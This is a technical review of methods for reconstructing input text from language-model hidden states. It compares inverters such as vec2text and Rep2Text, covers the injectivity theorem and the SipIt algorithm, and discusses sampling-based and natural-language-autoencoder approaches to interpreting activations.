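$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the original, and $B$ is a penalty for outputs that are too short. An exact copy scores 100. Some papers leave out the factor of 100 and report BLEU between 0 and 1.

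One test text was the phrase "released in the United States on May 2, 2003." From the single vector at its end, the T5-Base inverter produced "released in the United States on September 23, 2003." Counting punctuation marks as words, 9 of the 11 words match, as do 7 of 10 pairs, 5 of 9 triples and 3 of 8 four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so $B = 1$, and BLEU is about 59. The sentence's form and the year are right, but the day and month of the release are wrong.

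Another text was "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005." The same inverter produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005." The output again describes a move to a stadium in 2005, but it shares no four-word sequence with the original, so $p_4$ and the BLEU score for this pair are both zero. Evaluators often avoid this problem by adding up the counts over the whole test set before calculating BLEU. Still, this reconstruction is about as good as the previous one, and their very different scores show how much BLEU depends on where the errors fall in a short text.

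| Hidden states given to the inverter | Inverter | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| last token only | T5-Base | 13.34 |
| last token only | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.47 |
| all tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.46 |

Given all the states, the inverter reproduced the test texts nearly word for word. This is less surprising because the decoder then has one vector for every token of the text, and Feucht and colleagues found that a simple probe can still read nearby tokens from most positions. The score shows that the layer 15 states together retain the text, but not that any single state does. The single-state scores suggest that these inverters recover mostly the kind of sentence and some of its words from the last vector. The pattern was the same for Ministral-8B-Instruct, with scores of 4.38 and 3.49 from one state and 95.88 from all of them.

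The single-state scores probably underestimate what the vector contains. Li and colleagues trained T5-Base for at most two days, stopping before it converged, and say that longer training could improve it. The test texts also came from a dataset of facts, not from MS MARCO, and inverters usually do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. Even so, another model could often answer questions about the subject from these imperfect reconstructions.

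Surprisingly, T5-Base did twice as well as Llama with less than a thirtieth of the parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that models with a separate encoder may be better suited to inversion. That's possible, but the two inverters also received the vector differently. The vec2text code uses a trained network to spread it over 16 positions, while the Llama inverter received it in one. Rep2Text offers some evidence that this difference matters.

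### The Rep2Text adapter

Rep2Text, the inversion model of Zhao and colleagues, keeps a large language model as the decoder and puts most of the work into an adapter between the hidden state and the decoder. The design comes from models that process images, where a similar adapter turns image features into vectors that a language model can use like tokens. The adapter turns one hidden state $h^\ell$ into $k$ vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_k$:

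$$u = \mathrm{GELU}(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(h^\ell) + b_1),$$

$$[\tilde x_1; \ldots; \tilde x_k] = \mathrm{reshape}(W_2 u + b_2),$$

$$x_i = \mathrm{LN}(W_s h^\ell + g_i\,\tilde x_i).$$

Suppose the text has 16 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B is both the studied model and the decoder. LN normalises the hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and $W_1$ maps it to 2,048 numbers. GELU then transforms these nonlinearly. Without it, the two matrices would amount to a single linear map. $W_2$ maps the result to 65,536 numbers, which the reshaping step splits into 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

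The last line adds the hidden state to each of these vectors, so the decoder gets 16 variations of it. The learned number $g_i$ controls how far the $i$-th variation departs from the original. If the two models use vectors of the same dimension, $W_s$ leaves the hidden state unchanged. Otherwise, $W_s$ is a learned matrix that converts the hidden state to the decoder's dimension. The 16 vectors go in front of an instruction to reproduce the exact source text.

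The loss is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. The smoothing sets the target probability of the correct token to about 0.925 instead of 1 and spreads the remaining 0.075 evenly over the vocabulary.

In the standard set-up, Zhao and colleagues kept the decoder frozen and trained only the adapter, on 640,000 passages from Wikipedia. Even so, with the dimensions above, the adapter has about 143 million parameters, roughly two-thirds as many as the whole of T5-Base. Results kept improving as the training set grew from 10,000 passages to 640,000, though the last doubling brought only a small gain. They also improved as the number of vectors $k$ rose from 1 to 16, but got worse at 32, twice the length of the text. If using more vectors would also help the Llama inverter of Li and colleagues, its single input position could explain part of its low score.

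### How much of the text Rep2Text recovers

The main measure for Rep2Text is ROUGE-1, which counts single words and ignores their order. If $P$ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the original and $R$ is the share of the original's words that occur in the output, the usual form of the score is

$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A repeated word is matched only as many times as it appears in both texts. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The sentence with the wrong release date would get a ROUGE-1 of 0.82 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.70.

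Zhao and colleagues compared four studied models on 1,000 unseen Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens, always with Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder. For each studied model, they used the layer with the highest ROUGE-1, so the layer differs between models. They also had GPT-4.1-mini rate how well each reconstruction kept the topic, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| Studied model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Topic |
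|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The two Llama models were the hardest to invert, even though the decoder was also a Llama model. Gemma's hidden states gave the most exact words but the lowest topic score, so the ranking of models depends on whether one wants to recover exact wording or topic. Results also varied a lot between passages, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 in ROUGE-1. Some reconstructions were perfect, while others had errors like the one in the release-date example. In one case, "List of shipwrecks in September 1842" was reconstructed as the list for January 1840, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.8.

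Wikipedia's stock phrases help raise reconstruction scores. For a disambiguation page on the name Rob James, Rep2Text produced one for Mark Jones, with "may refer to" and "(singer)" in the right places. ROUGE-1 was 0.4, not far below the average for Llama-3.1-8B, although the name, the only thing specific to this page, was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini gave this reconstruction full marks for preserving entities, and did the same when the rapper and producer Tyler, the Creator was replaced by the producer Metro Boomin. The entity scores for Wikipedia passages, mostly around 0.7, therefore can't mean that 70% of names survive. They seem to measure something closer to whether the right kind of name appears.

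Training the decoder as well made little difference. Zhao and colleagues took a trained adapter and trained it further, together with LoRA additions to the decoder, on another 960,000 passages. ROUGE-1 rose by 0.03 and ROUGE-2 by 0.05. Some of that gain may have come from the adapter's extra training rather than from the decoder.

### Longer texts

The vector has a fixed size, so longer texts should be harder to recover. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each text length. For the longest texts, they used Llama-3.2-3B as both the studied model and the decoder, and they repeated the 16-token test with it for comparison.

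| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The exact wording disappears much faster than the topic. ROUGE-1 seems to level off at 0.30, probably because it counts words like "the", "of" and "in", which any two long English texts share many times over, rather than because the vector preserves a constant share of the words. ROUGE-2, which common words raise less easily, is close to zero by 128 tokens.

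Rep2Text can still reconstruct some long texts almost completely. Its reconstruction of a 64-token passage on the film *Rush Hour 2* included the director, the writer and Jackie Chan, and had a ROUGE-1 of 0.84. The decoder may have supplied much of this from memory, because the passage is the opening of a Wikipedia article on a well-known film and was very likely in its original training data. The vector would then only need to identify the film and the type of text, so I wouldn't conclude that it contained 64 tokens' worth of detail. For a less familiar passage, on how an American punk band had credited its members under pseudonyms, Rep2Text kept the pseudonyms but invented a guitarist and an explanation involving a driver's licence.

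### Is the decoder only guessing?

A decoder trained on Wikipedia can write plausible Wikipedia sentences without a hidden state. To measure how much this ability contributes to an inverter's score, Zhao and colleagues trained an inverter on mismatched pairs, in which each hidden state came with the text of an unrelated passage. The hidden state is then useless for predicting the text, so the inverter's score must come from general regularities in the language. They used Mistral-7B as the studied model and Llama-3.2-3B as the decoder.

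ROUGE-L fell from 0.474 with correct pairs to 0.076 with random ones. In another version, the inverter had to write the correct text's words in reverse order. A frozen language model is poorly suited to this because it was trained to continue ordinary sentences, but ROUGE-L was still 0.410. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that Rep2Text uses information from the specific vector.

The control with randomly paired vectors shows that the decoder uses the vector, but not how much information it takes from it. The decoder could extract only a topic and a sentence type, then fill in everything else. In the *Rush Hour 2* example, a randomly paired vector would lead to the wrong film and a score near zero, whether the right vector contained the director's name or only the title. A more demanding control would pair each text with the vector of a very similar one, such as the introduction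 to another film by the same director. If the score dropped only slightly, most of it would reflect the general type of text.

### Does a larger decoder help?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a decoder's model family matters more than its size. They used five decoders to read the same layer-10 states of Mistral-7B. The Llama decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters both reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.52, while the Qwen-2.5 decoders with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 0.48, 0.47 and 0.51.

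The second half of that conclusion seems well supported, at least for short passages, since a decoder with 3 billion parameters did as well as one with 72 billion. The evidence for a family effect is weaker. The gap between the Llama decoders and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is 0.04, the same as the gap between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models. With 1,000 test passages, a difference of 0.04 is too large to be due to the choice of passages, but each decoder was trained only once, and a second run might give a somewhat different score. The Qwen models were also trained for five epochs instead of three, some with different learning rates and batch sizes. Finally, the comparison covers only two families, which is little evidence for a general claim.

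The decoder need not be a copy of the studied model. Reconstructions from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states had a ROUGE-1 of 0.46 with the same model as decoder and 0.45 with Llama-3.1-8B. By contrast, patching between model families, which used a fitted affine map to translate the states, gave inconsistent results. An adapter trained on the reconstruction task itself appears to translate states much better, although reproducing text is also a different task from answering a question about it.

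### Clinical text

The training passages and all the test passages so far come from Wikipedia. To test Rep2Text on other material, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B summarise 2,500 patient notes from a public dataset, each in one sentence of at most 25 tokens with the patient's name, date of birth, gender and main symptoms. They compared Rep2Text, with Qwen-2.5-14B as its decoder, to a version of vec2text they trained on the same Wikipedia data. The studied model in the scores below is Mistral-7B.

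| Inverter | ROUGE-1, Wikipedia | ROUGE-1, clinical | BLEU, Wikipedia | BLEU, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rep2Text | 0.41 | 0.37 | 15 | 10 |
| Vec2text, base model | 0.38 | 0.14 | 15 | 4 |
| Vec2text, 50 corrections | 0.38 | 0.13 | 15 | 3 |

Rep2Text and vec2text performed nearly equally on Wikipedia text. With Llama-3.1-8B as the studied model, the vec2text base model was slightly ahead. On the clinical sentences, Rep2Text kept most of its score, while vec2text's score fell sharply. For a sentence about a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods and fatigue, the vec2text base model wrote about a man who was born and died in New York City. Rep2Text preserved the clinical setting but still invented some details, in one case an implausible body mass index.

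Zhao and colleagues argue that decoder size is unlikely to explain this gap, because a 3-billion-parameter Llama decoder did as well as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Wikipedia. But T5-Base is more than ten times smaller than the Llama decoder, and results on Wikipedia are weak evidence about unfamiliar text. Training also seems relevant, because vec2text changed all of T5-Base's weights using only Wikipedia, while Rep2Text's frozen decoder kept whatever it had learned about medical language. The clinical sentences were also generated by a Qwen-2.5 model, so a decoder from the same family may have reproduced their phrasing more easily. A Llama decoder, or sentences written by doctors, would make the test fairer.

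The corrector's failure is perhaps the most informative result. The corrector turned a mediocre first guess into an exact copy on text embeddings, but on hidden states it left the guess unchanged or made it slightly worse, even though its training loss had gone down as expected. Zhao and colleagues suggest that last-token states give a less informative signal for editing. This makes sense because a guess with more of the right content usually lies closer to the target in an embedding space, whereas a last-token state depends heavily on what should come next. Changing a birth date early in the sentence may therefore barely move the vector, or move it in a direction that has little to do with the date.

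### Why the scores don't compare

Li and colleagues report a BLEU of 13, while Zhao and colleagues report that Rep2Text recovers "roughly half of the tokens". These results differ in almost every respect that affects such a score, so they don't show that Rep2Text is several times better.

| | Single-state inverters (T5-Base, Llama) | Rep2Text, 16-token test |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 8.8 million web passages | 640,000 Wikipedia passages |
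| Test texts | from a dataset of facts, unlike the training texts | unseen Wikipedia passages, like the training texts |
| Length | varies | always 16 tokens |
| Source layer | 15 | the best of several |
| Score for Llama-3.1-8B | BLEU 13.34 and 6.47 | ROUGE-1 0.48 |

The metric alone accounts for much of the apparent gap. ROUGE-1 gives credit for every matching word regardless of position, while BLEU also requires matching sequences of up to four words. The clinical comparison reports both scores for the same outputs. With Llama-3.1-8B as the studied model and 32-token Wikipedia passages, Rep2Text had a ROUGE-1 of 0.36 and a BLEU of 12. That BLEU score is slightly below the unconverged T5-Base inverter's 13.34.

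This doesn't make the two methods equal either. Rep2Text had the advantage of familiar test texts of a known length, while T5-Base had far more training passages and, judging by the published examples, shorter texts to reconstruct. Fixed length helps because the adapter can learn one output slot per token and the decoder never has to work out where the passage began. To find out which inverter recovers more, one would have to train and test both on the same texts, using the same vectors from the same layer, and score the outputs with the same code. The Wikipedia comparison between Rep2Text and vec2text comes closest to this. Their ROUGE-1 scores differed by at most 0.03 before any correction steps.

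## If different texts give different hidden states, why is recovery not exact?

Rep2Text recovers only about half of the tokens in a 16-token passage from the hidden state at its last token. Yet *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in practically every language model of the usual kind, two different texts never give exactly the same last-token state. If a model has this property, called injectivity, only the text "She moved to the United States" gives the vector at its last token, "States". Both results can be right, because there may be no practical way to find the one text that gives a particular vector.

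### The injectivity theorem

The theorem covers decoder-only models, in which no position receives information from later ones. It assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that near each point a power series describes it exactly. The activation function GELU meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it has a corner at zero. The initial parameters must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

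Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer state at the last token of text $s$ in a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\theta_T$ be the parameters after $T$ training steps. Then, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all pairs of texts up to the maximum length.

The proof considers the squared distance between the states of two different texts, $g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$. The model is a combination of analytic parts, so $g$ is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area. A single parameter setting with $g > 0$ therefore shows that the two states are equal, or collide, only on a set with no volume. Such a setting is easy to construct. If the texts differ in their last token, switching off the layers reduces the final state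 to that token's embedding plus its position, and the embeddings can be chosen to differ. If the texts differ earlier, an attention head can be set to copy the first differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the parameter settings that produce a collision for any pair still have no volume in total, and a random initialisation avoids them with probability one.

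After any fixed number of training steps, the parameters still cause no collisions, because a gradient step is also an analytic map. Outside another set without volume, a step can stretch or bend the parameter space, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

"Almost surely" means that, with probability one over the random choice of initial parameters, no two different texts give the same hidden state. Someone could build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, but random initialisation has probability zero of producing such a model, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 0.5.

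The theorem guarantees that the vectors differ, but not by how much. It also holds for untrained networks with random weights, so we can't infer from injectivity what a model has learned to keep. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inverter fails, the cause isn't missing information. That's correct in the theorem's strict sense, but the information may lie in differences too small for a decoder or the model's later layers to use.

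The theorem also treats parameters and states as real numbers, while computers round them. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token needs about 17 bits, so there are more possible texts than vectors beyond roughly 3,900 tokens. Some texts of that length must therefore share a vector, and Llama-3.1-8B accepts texts of more than 100,000 tokens. A 16-token text needs only about 272 bits, so the limited number of vectors can't explain why Rep2Text fails on it.

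*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) refines the theorem by treating each layer separately. At each layer, either some pair of texts has the same hidden state whatever the parameters are, or almost every parameter setting gives all texts different hidden states. The first case occurs at the embedding layer of models such as Llama, which use position information only inside attention. There, the embedding at "States" is the same for every text that ends in this token. The proof also covers training with smooth optimisers such as Adam, but not clipping or low-precision updates, which are common in real training.

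### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model. No two states were closer than $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 after the last layer.

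In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They again report no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs per model. That is ten times the number of token pairs in the vocabulary of Gemma-3-1B, one of the two models, so they apparently compared only continuations of the same prompt. Such texts differ only in their last token, which should be the easiest difference to see in that token's state. Most pairs in the first test probably differed almost everywhere. Neither test focuses on the difficult case for inversion, two long texts that differ in one early detail, such as a birth date.

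In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits, but found a few after rounding them to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. These results are compatible because rounding the weights only gives a slightly different model, while rounding the states can merge neighbouring vectors directly.

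Von Strauss also measured the distance between two states divided by the number of positions at which the texts differ. For the hardest pairs, this ratio shrinks as texts get longer, which would make long texts harder to tell apart. But part of the decline may occur because two unrelated long texts differ in more positions than two unrelated short ones, so the distance is divided by a larger number. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the smallest undivided distance rises with length for short texts and then levels off.

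### SipIt needs every position

Nikolaou and colleagues use injectivity to build an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact text. It requires access to the model and to one layer's hidden states at every position in the text. For "She moved to the United States", it works as follows.

1. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on one candidate token after another until the state it gets matches the given one, which happens at "She".
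2. It keeps "She" and tries candidates for the next token until the state at position 2 matches. This gives "moved".
3. It continues in the same way to the last position.

Each step works because SipIt has already recovered every token to the left, so only one token is unknown. For $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, it needs at most $T\,|V|$ trials. Errors in the given states don't affect recovery as long as they are less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

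SipIt uses gradients to decide which candidate tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order. A tenth of these prompts were random tokens, so it doesn't rely on the text being plausible. On Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered 10-token prompts without error after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Li and colleagues' inverter also scored high when given the states of all tokens, which is consistent with these results.

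### Gradient-based inversion of GPT-2

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also uses the states at every position, taken from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Its method also recovers the text from left to right, but at each position it starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's state at that position is close to the given one. It then finds the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that vector and tests them in order of distance. It accepts the first token that reproduces the given state, or uses the nearest one if none does.

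They tried three settings on 10-token prompts from C4, a collection of web pages. An exact match means that all ten tokens are right.

| Gradient steps, at most | Tokens tested, at most | Prompts | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise in exact matches from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider window of candidate tokens, but they also doubled the number of gradient steps. A separate run with 2,000 steps and the old window of 2,000 tokens reached about 84%, so the extra steps seem to account for roughly half of the gain. That split is uncertain because the run apparently used only 50 prompts. The wider window was also bound to help, since 10,000 tokens are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, and testing the whole vocabulary would amount to the exhaustive search that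 SipIt's guarantee covers.

Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SipIt was faster and more accurate, with 100% exact matches at 0.65 seconds per token, while the two slower settings took 17.8 and 30.6 seconds per token on the same prompts. The new method's main advantage is that one can find where it failed by running the recovered text through GPT-2 after each choice and comparing the states. The accumulated error stayed near $10^{-11}$ for correct recoveries, but jumped after a wrong token and ended about ten orders of magnitude higher.

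### With only the last vector

This position-by-position search can't start from the vector at "States" alone. The correct last token won't reproduce that vector unless the tokens before it are also right, and checking those tokens requires the earlier states, which are missing. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle but leave an efficient algorithm to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) mistakenly describes SipIt as reconstructing a text from this one vector.

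It helps to separate three claims: the vector determines the text, a search can find the text, and a trained decoder outputs it.

The theorem supports only the claim that the vector determines the text. This does imply that an exhaustive search would succeed, given exact enough arithmetic, because anyone with the model can run a candidate text and compare the result with the given vector. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 16-token texts is

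$$128{,}000^{16} \approx 5 \times 10^{81}.$$

Given the hidden states at all 16 positions, SipIt needs at most $16 \times 128{,}000$, or about 2 million, trials. Most of the $5 \times 10^{81}$ texts are gibberish, so a search could skip them. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, $10^{16}$ texts would remain, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 years.

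A better search would use the distance to the given vector as a guide, but similar feedback didn't help vec2text correct the text it had guessed from hidden states.

A trained decoder doesn't search in this way, and it can easily miss the small difference that separates 1954 from 1974. Such a mistake shows that this decoder couldn't use the difference, not that the vectors are the same. A researcher can check the reconstructed text by running it through the studied model. If the resulting vector differs from the original, the text is wrong somewhere, though the check doesn't show where.

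Picking the right text from a list is much easier than reconstructing it. Bell added random noise to last-token states and tested whether an attacker could still pick the right text, of 32 or 64 tokens, from a list with 50,000 others. None of the 1,536 forms of Gaussian noise tested both kept the model's predictions moderately intact and hid the text moderately well. This is good evidence that the states of real texts are well separated, at least from those of the other texts on such a list. But with the candidates already listed, choosing among 50,000 texts takes only about 16 bits of information, compared with 272 for an arbitrary 16-token text.

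### Sampling texts with nearby states

Instead of looking for the one text behind a vector, a researcher can ask which other texts give nearly the same vector. If "He moved to the United States" and "They flew to the United States" both give a vector close to the original, while "She moved to the United Kingdom" doesn't, the vector distinguishes countries more sharply than people or verbs. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, take the content of a vector $h$ to be whatever the texts in this set have in common:

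$$B_\epsilon(h) = \{x : D(f(x), h) \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector that the model computes for text $x$ at the same place in the network, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the threshold, usually 0.1. For some tasks $D$ is the ordinary distance divided by the length of $h$, and for others it is the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors.

To find such texts, they train a decoder to reconstruct inputs from vectors, much like the inversion models above. They make its output less exact by adding noise to the vector and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. They run every sample through the studied model and measure its distance from $h$. If a sample has several positions, they use the one whose vector is closest to $h$.

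This check keeps wrong texts out of the set, an advantage over a single reconstruction, but it can't reveal texts that the decoder never produces. If a decoder always produced "the United States" even though "America" gave almost the same vector, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the vector preserves the wording. In one task, Huang and colleagues enumerated inputs to verify that the samples were representative, but this isn't feasible for ordinary language.

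One of their examples is a small model that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. They examined its vector at the final "g" of a string with three occurrences of that letter. Before the first layer's MLP, the strings with vectors within the threshold all had "g" as the letter to count, but some contained it three times and others four. After the MLP, all of them contained it three times. In the next layer, at the colon just before the answer, the strings within the threshold still had a count of three, but the letter being counted was not always "g". The vector there encoded the count but little about the letter, which was no longer needed for the answer.

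*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) replaces the sharp boundary with weights that can fall off gradually with distance:

$$P(x; h) \propto k\!\left(\frac{D(f(x), h)}{\epsilon}\right), \quad \text{for example } k(u) = e^{-u^2}.$$

Luo and colleagues add the noise during training, so that the decoder learns to write varied texts instead of memorising one text per vector. Their decoder also receives the vector through extra components in its layers. They compared their method with InversionView on GPT-2 Small's attention heads, using the same sharp threshold for both. On average, 3.5% of their samples fell outside the threshold, compared with 10.2% for InversionView. For the most difficult head, 31.7% still fell outside, compared with 60.5% for InversionView.

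They also score the samples instead of inspecting them by eye. They choose a feature, such as the recipient's name, and calculate how often the samples have the same value as the original text. For example, they tested "After John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should continue with "John". For one attention head in layer 9, all ten published samples had John as the recipient, while the places, the objects and the other person varied. This agrees with earlier work that identified the head as one that copies this name.

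Both methods depend on the texts used to train the decoder. The name experiment used sentences from templates, so "nearby" means nearby among such sentences. Quite different texts might also give a similar vector. Luo and colleagues report reliable results only for inputs of a few dozen tokens. According to its abstract, the ICML 2026 version of *InverseScope* works on models of up to 14 billion parameters and on inputs unlike its training data.

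### How near is near enough?

When $\epsilon = 0$, the set contains only texts that produce exactly the same vector. For a last-token state, injectivity means that this is only the original text, so every word would count as content. If $\epsilon$ is large enough, the set includes every text and no word would count as content. The interesting readings come from values in between, and they depend on which value is chosen.

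Huang and colleagues show the effect of the threshold with a small model that adds three-digit numbers. For one vector from the sum 550 + 737, a threshold below 0.009 gives only sums whose first number starts with 5 and whose second starts with 7. Between 0.009 and 0.073, the order no longer matters, so 710 + 571 is also included. Just above 0.073, the 7 can change as well, and the samples share only a 5 in one of the hundreds places. Huang and colleagues argue that these readings agree and differ only in detail. That seems right for the information each threshold reveals, but it would be wrong to conclude from the largest threshold alone that the vector doesn't contain the 7.

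A very small threshold can mislead in the other direction. At the plus sign in the same model, no two vectors were more than 0.0184 apart, whatever the number. The ten samples nearest to one vector all started with 98 or 89, which suggests that the vector contains the first two digits. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the vector with its average, the model's output hardly changed, so the model was probably not using these small differences.

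They chose thresholds at which the samples showed coherent concepts. This is sensible for generating hypotheses, but it makes a coherent set of samples weak evidence by itself. A stronger test would fix the threshold in advance or report the distance at which the samples stop sharing a feature.

The samples also need a baseline. For another head in layer 9, Luo and colleagues note that the vector seems to preserve the object, "drink". All nine published samples at distances below 0.1 mention a drink, and the next one, at 0.137, mentions a kiss. But "drink" also appears in seven of the ten samples they use to illustrate a different feature, the repeated name, for a layer 7 head. So the decoder may simply write "drink" often. Comparing the score with its value for unrelated vectors would show how much of the agreement comes from the vector.

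Both distance measures treat all directions in the vector alike, but the model may not. Bell compared the directions in which a small change most affects the next-token prediction with the directions in which the states of different texts differ. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. Two texts may therefore have nearby states that lead to different predictions, or distant states that lead to almost the same one. Causal activation patching can test a reading without relying on distance. In the letter-counting model, Huang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the two attention heads that they thought carried the count with outputs from a string that differed in one letter. Replacing either head's output alone produced the whole change in the model's answer, as their reading predicted.

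## Does training a model to describe hidden states in words work better?

To train an inversion model, a researcher needs only the texts that produced the hidden states. Training a model to describe hidden states is harder because nobody knows everything that a hidden state represents, so there is no list of correct descriptions to train on. A description of the vector at "States", for example, might be that the model has identified a country and expects the sentence to end. One solution is to train on questions whose answers the researcher already knows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards any description from which a second model can rebuild the hidden state.

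### Models that answer questions about hidden states

In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about hidden states from conversations with known properties. In one training example, a user asks a chatbot for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The fine-tuned model receives hidden states from the conversation, is asked how the chatbot engages the user, and learns to answer that the chatbot presents such paradoxes. Karvonen and colleagues, who call such models Activation Oracles, found that the models answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct the text around a hidden state.

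LatentQA can read several tokens at once, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests of its training method, LIT. Those tests therefore don't show what a single state contains. Both LatentQA and Activation Oracles can also work from one state.

Researchers can train a model to describe hidden states only where they know the right answer. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own Activation Oracles and found that simply rewording the questions raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When they asked one of these models about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

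### A description that has to rebuild the vector

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the studied model. It works as follows for the vector at "States".

1. The researcher saves the vector $h$ at the source layer and rescales it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The vector, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one special token, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs.
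3. The reconstructor reads only this description. It has the studied model's layers up to the source layer, and a learned affine map turns the state at its last token into an estimate $\hat h$.

Training tries to make the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

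where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. An FVE of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the average.

Training has to begin with a supervised warm start, because a verbalizer that has never received a middle-layer vector in place of an embedding writes nonsense. In some early runs, the text also became garbled while the FVE went up. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginning of a text and lists four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the list. Claude isn't given the hidden state, so at this point the verbalizer is imitating another model's guesses about it. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

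Reinforcement learning follows, because there is no longer a correct text to imitate, and the verbalizer's choice of words is a random draw that gradients can't pass through. For each hidden state, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions $z_1, \ldots, z_K$. Each gets a reward based on its reconstruction error, which the usual algorithm, GRPO, compares with the rest of the group:

$$r_k = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z_k)\rVert^2, \qquad A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

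AR is the reconstructor. Training makes descriptions with a positive $A_k$ more likely and the others less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its behaviour after the warm start, mainly to keep its writing fluent.

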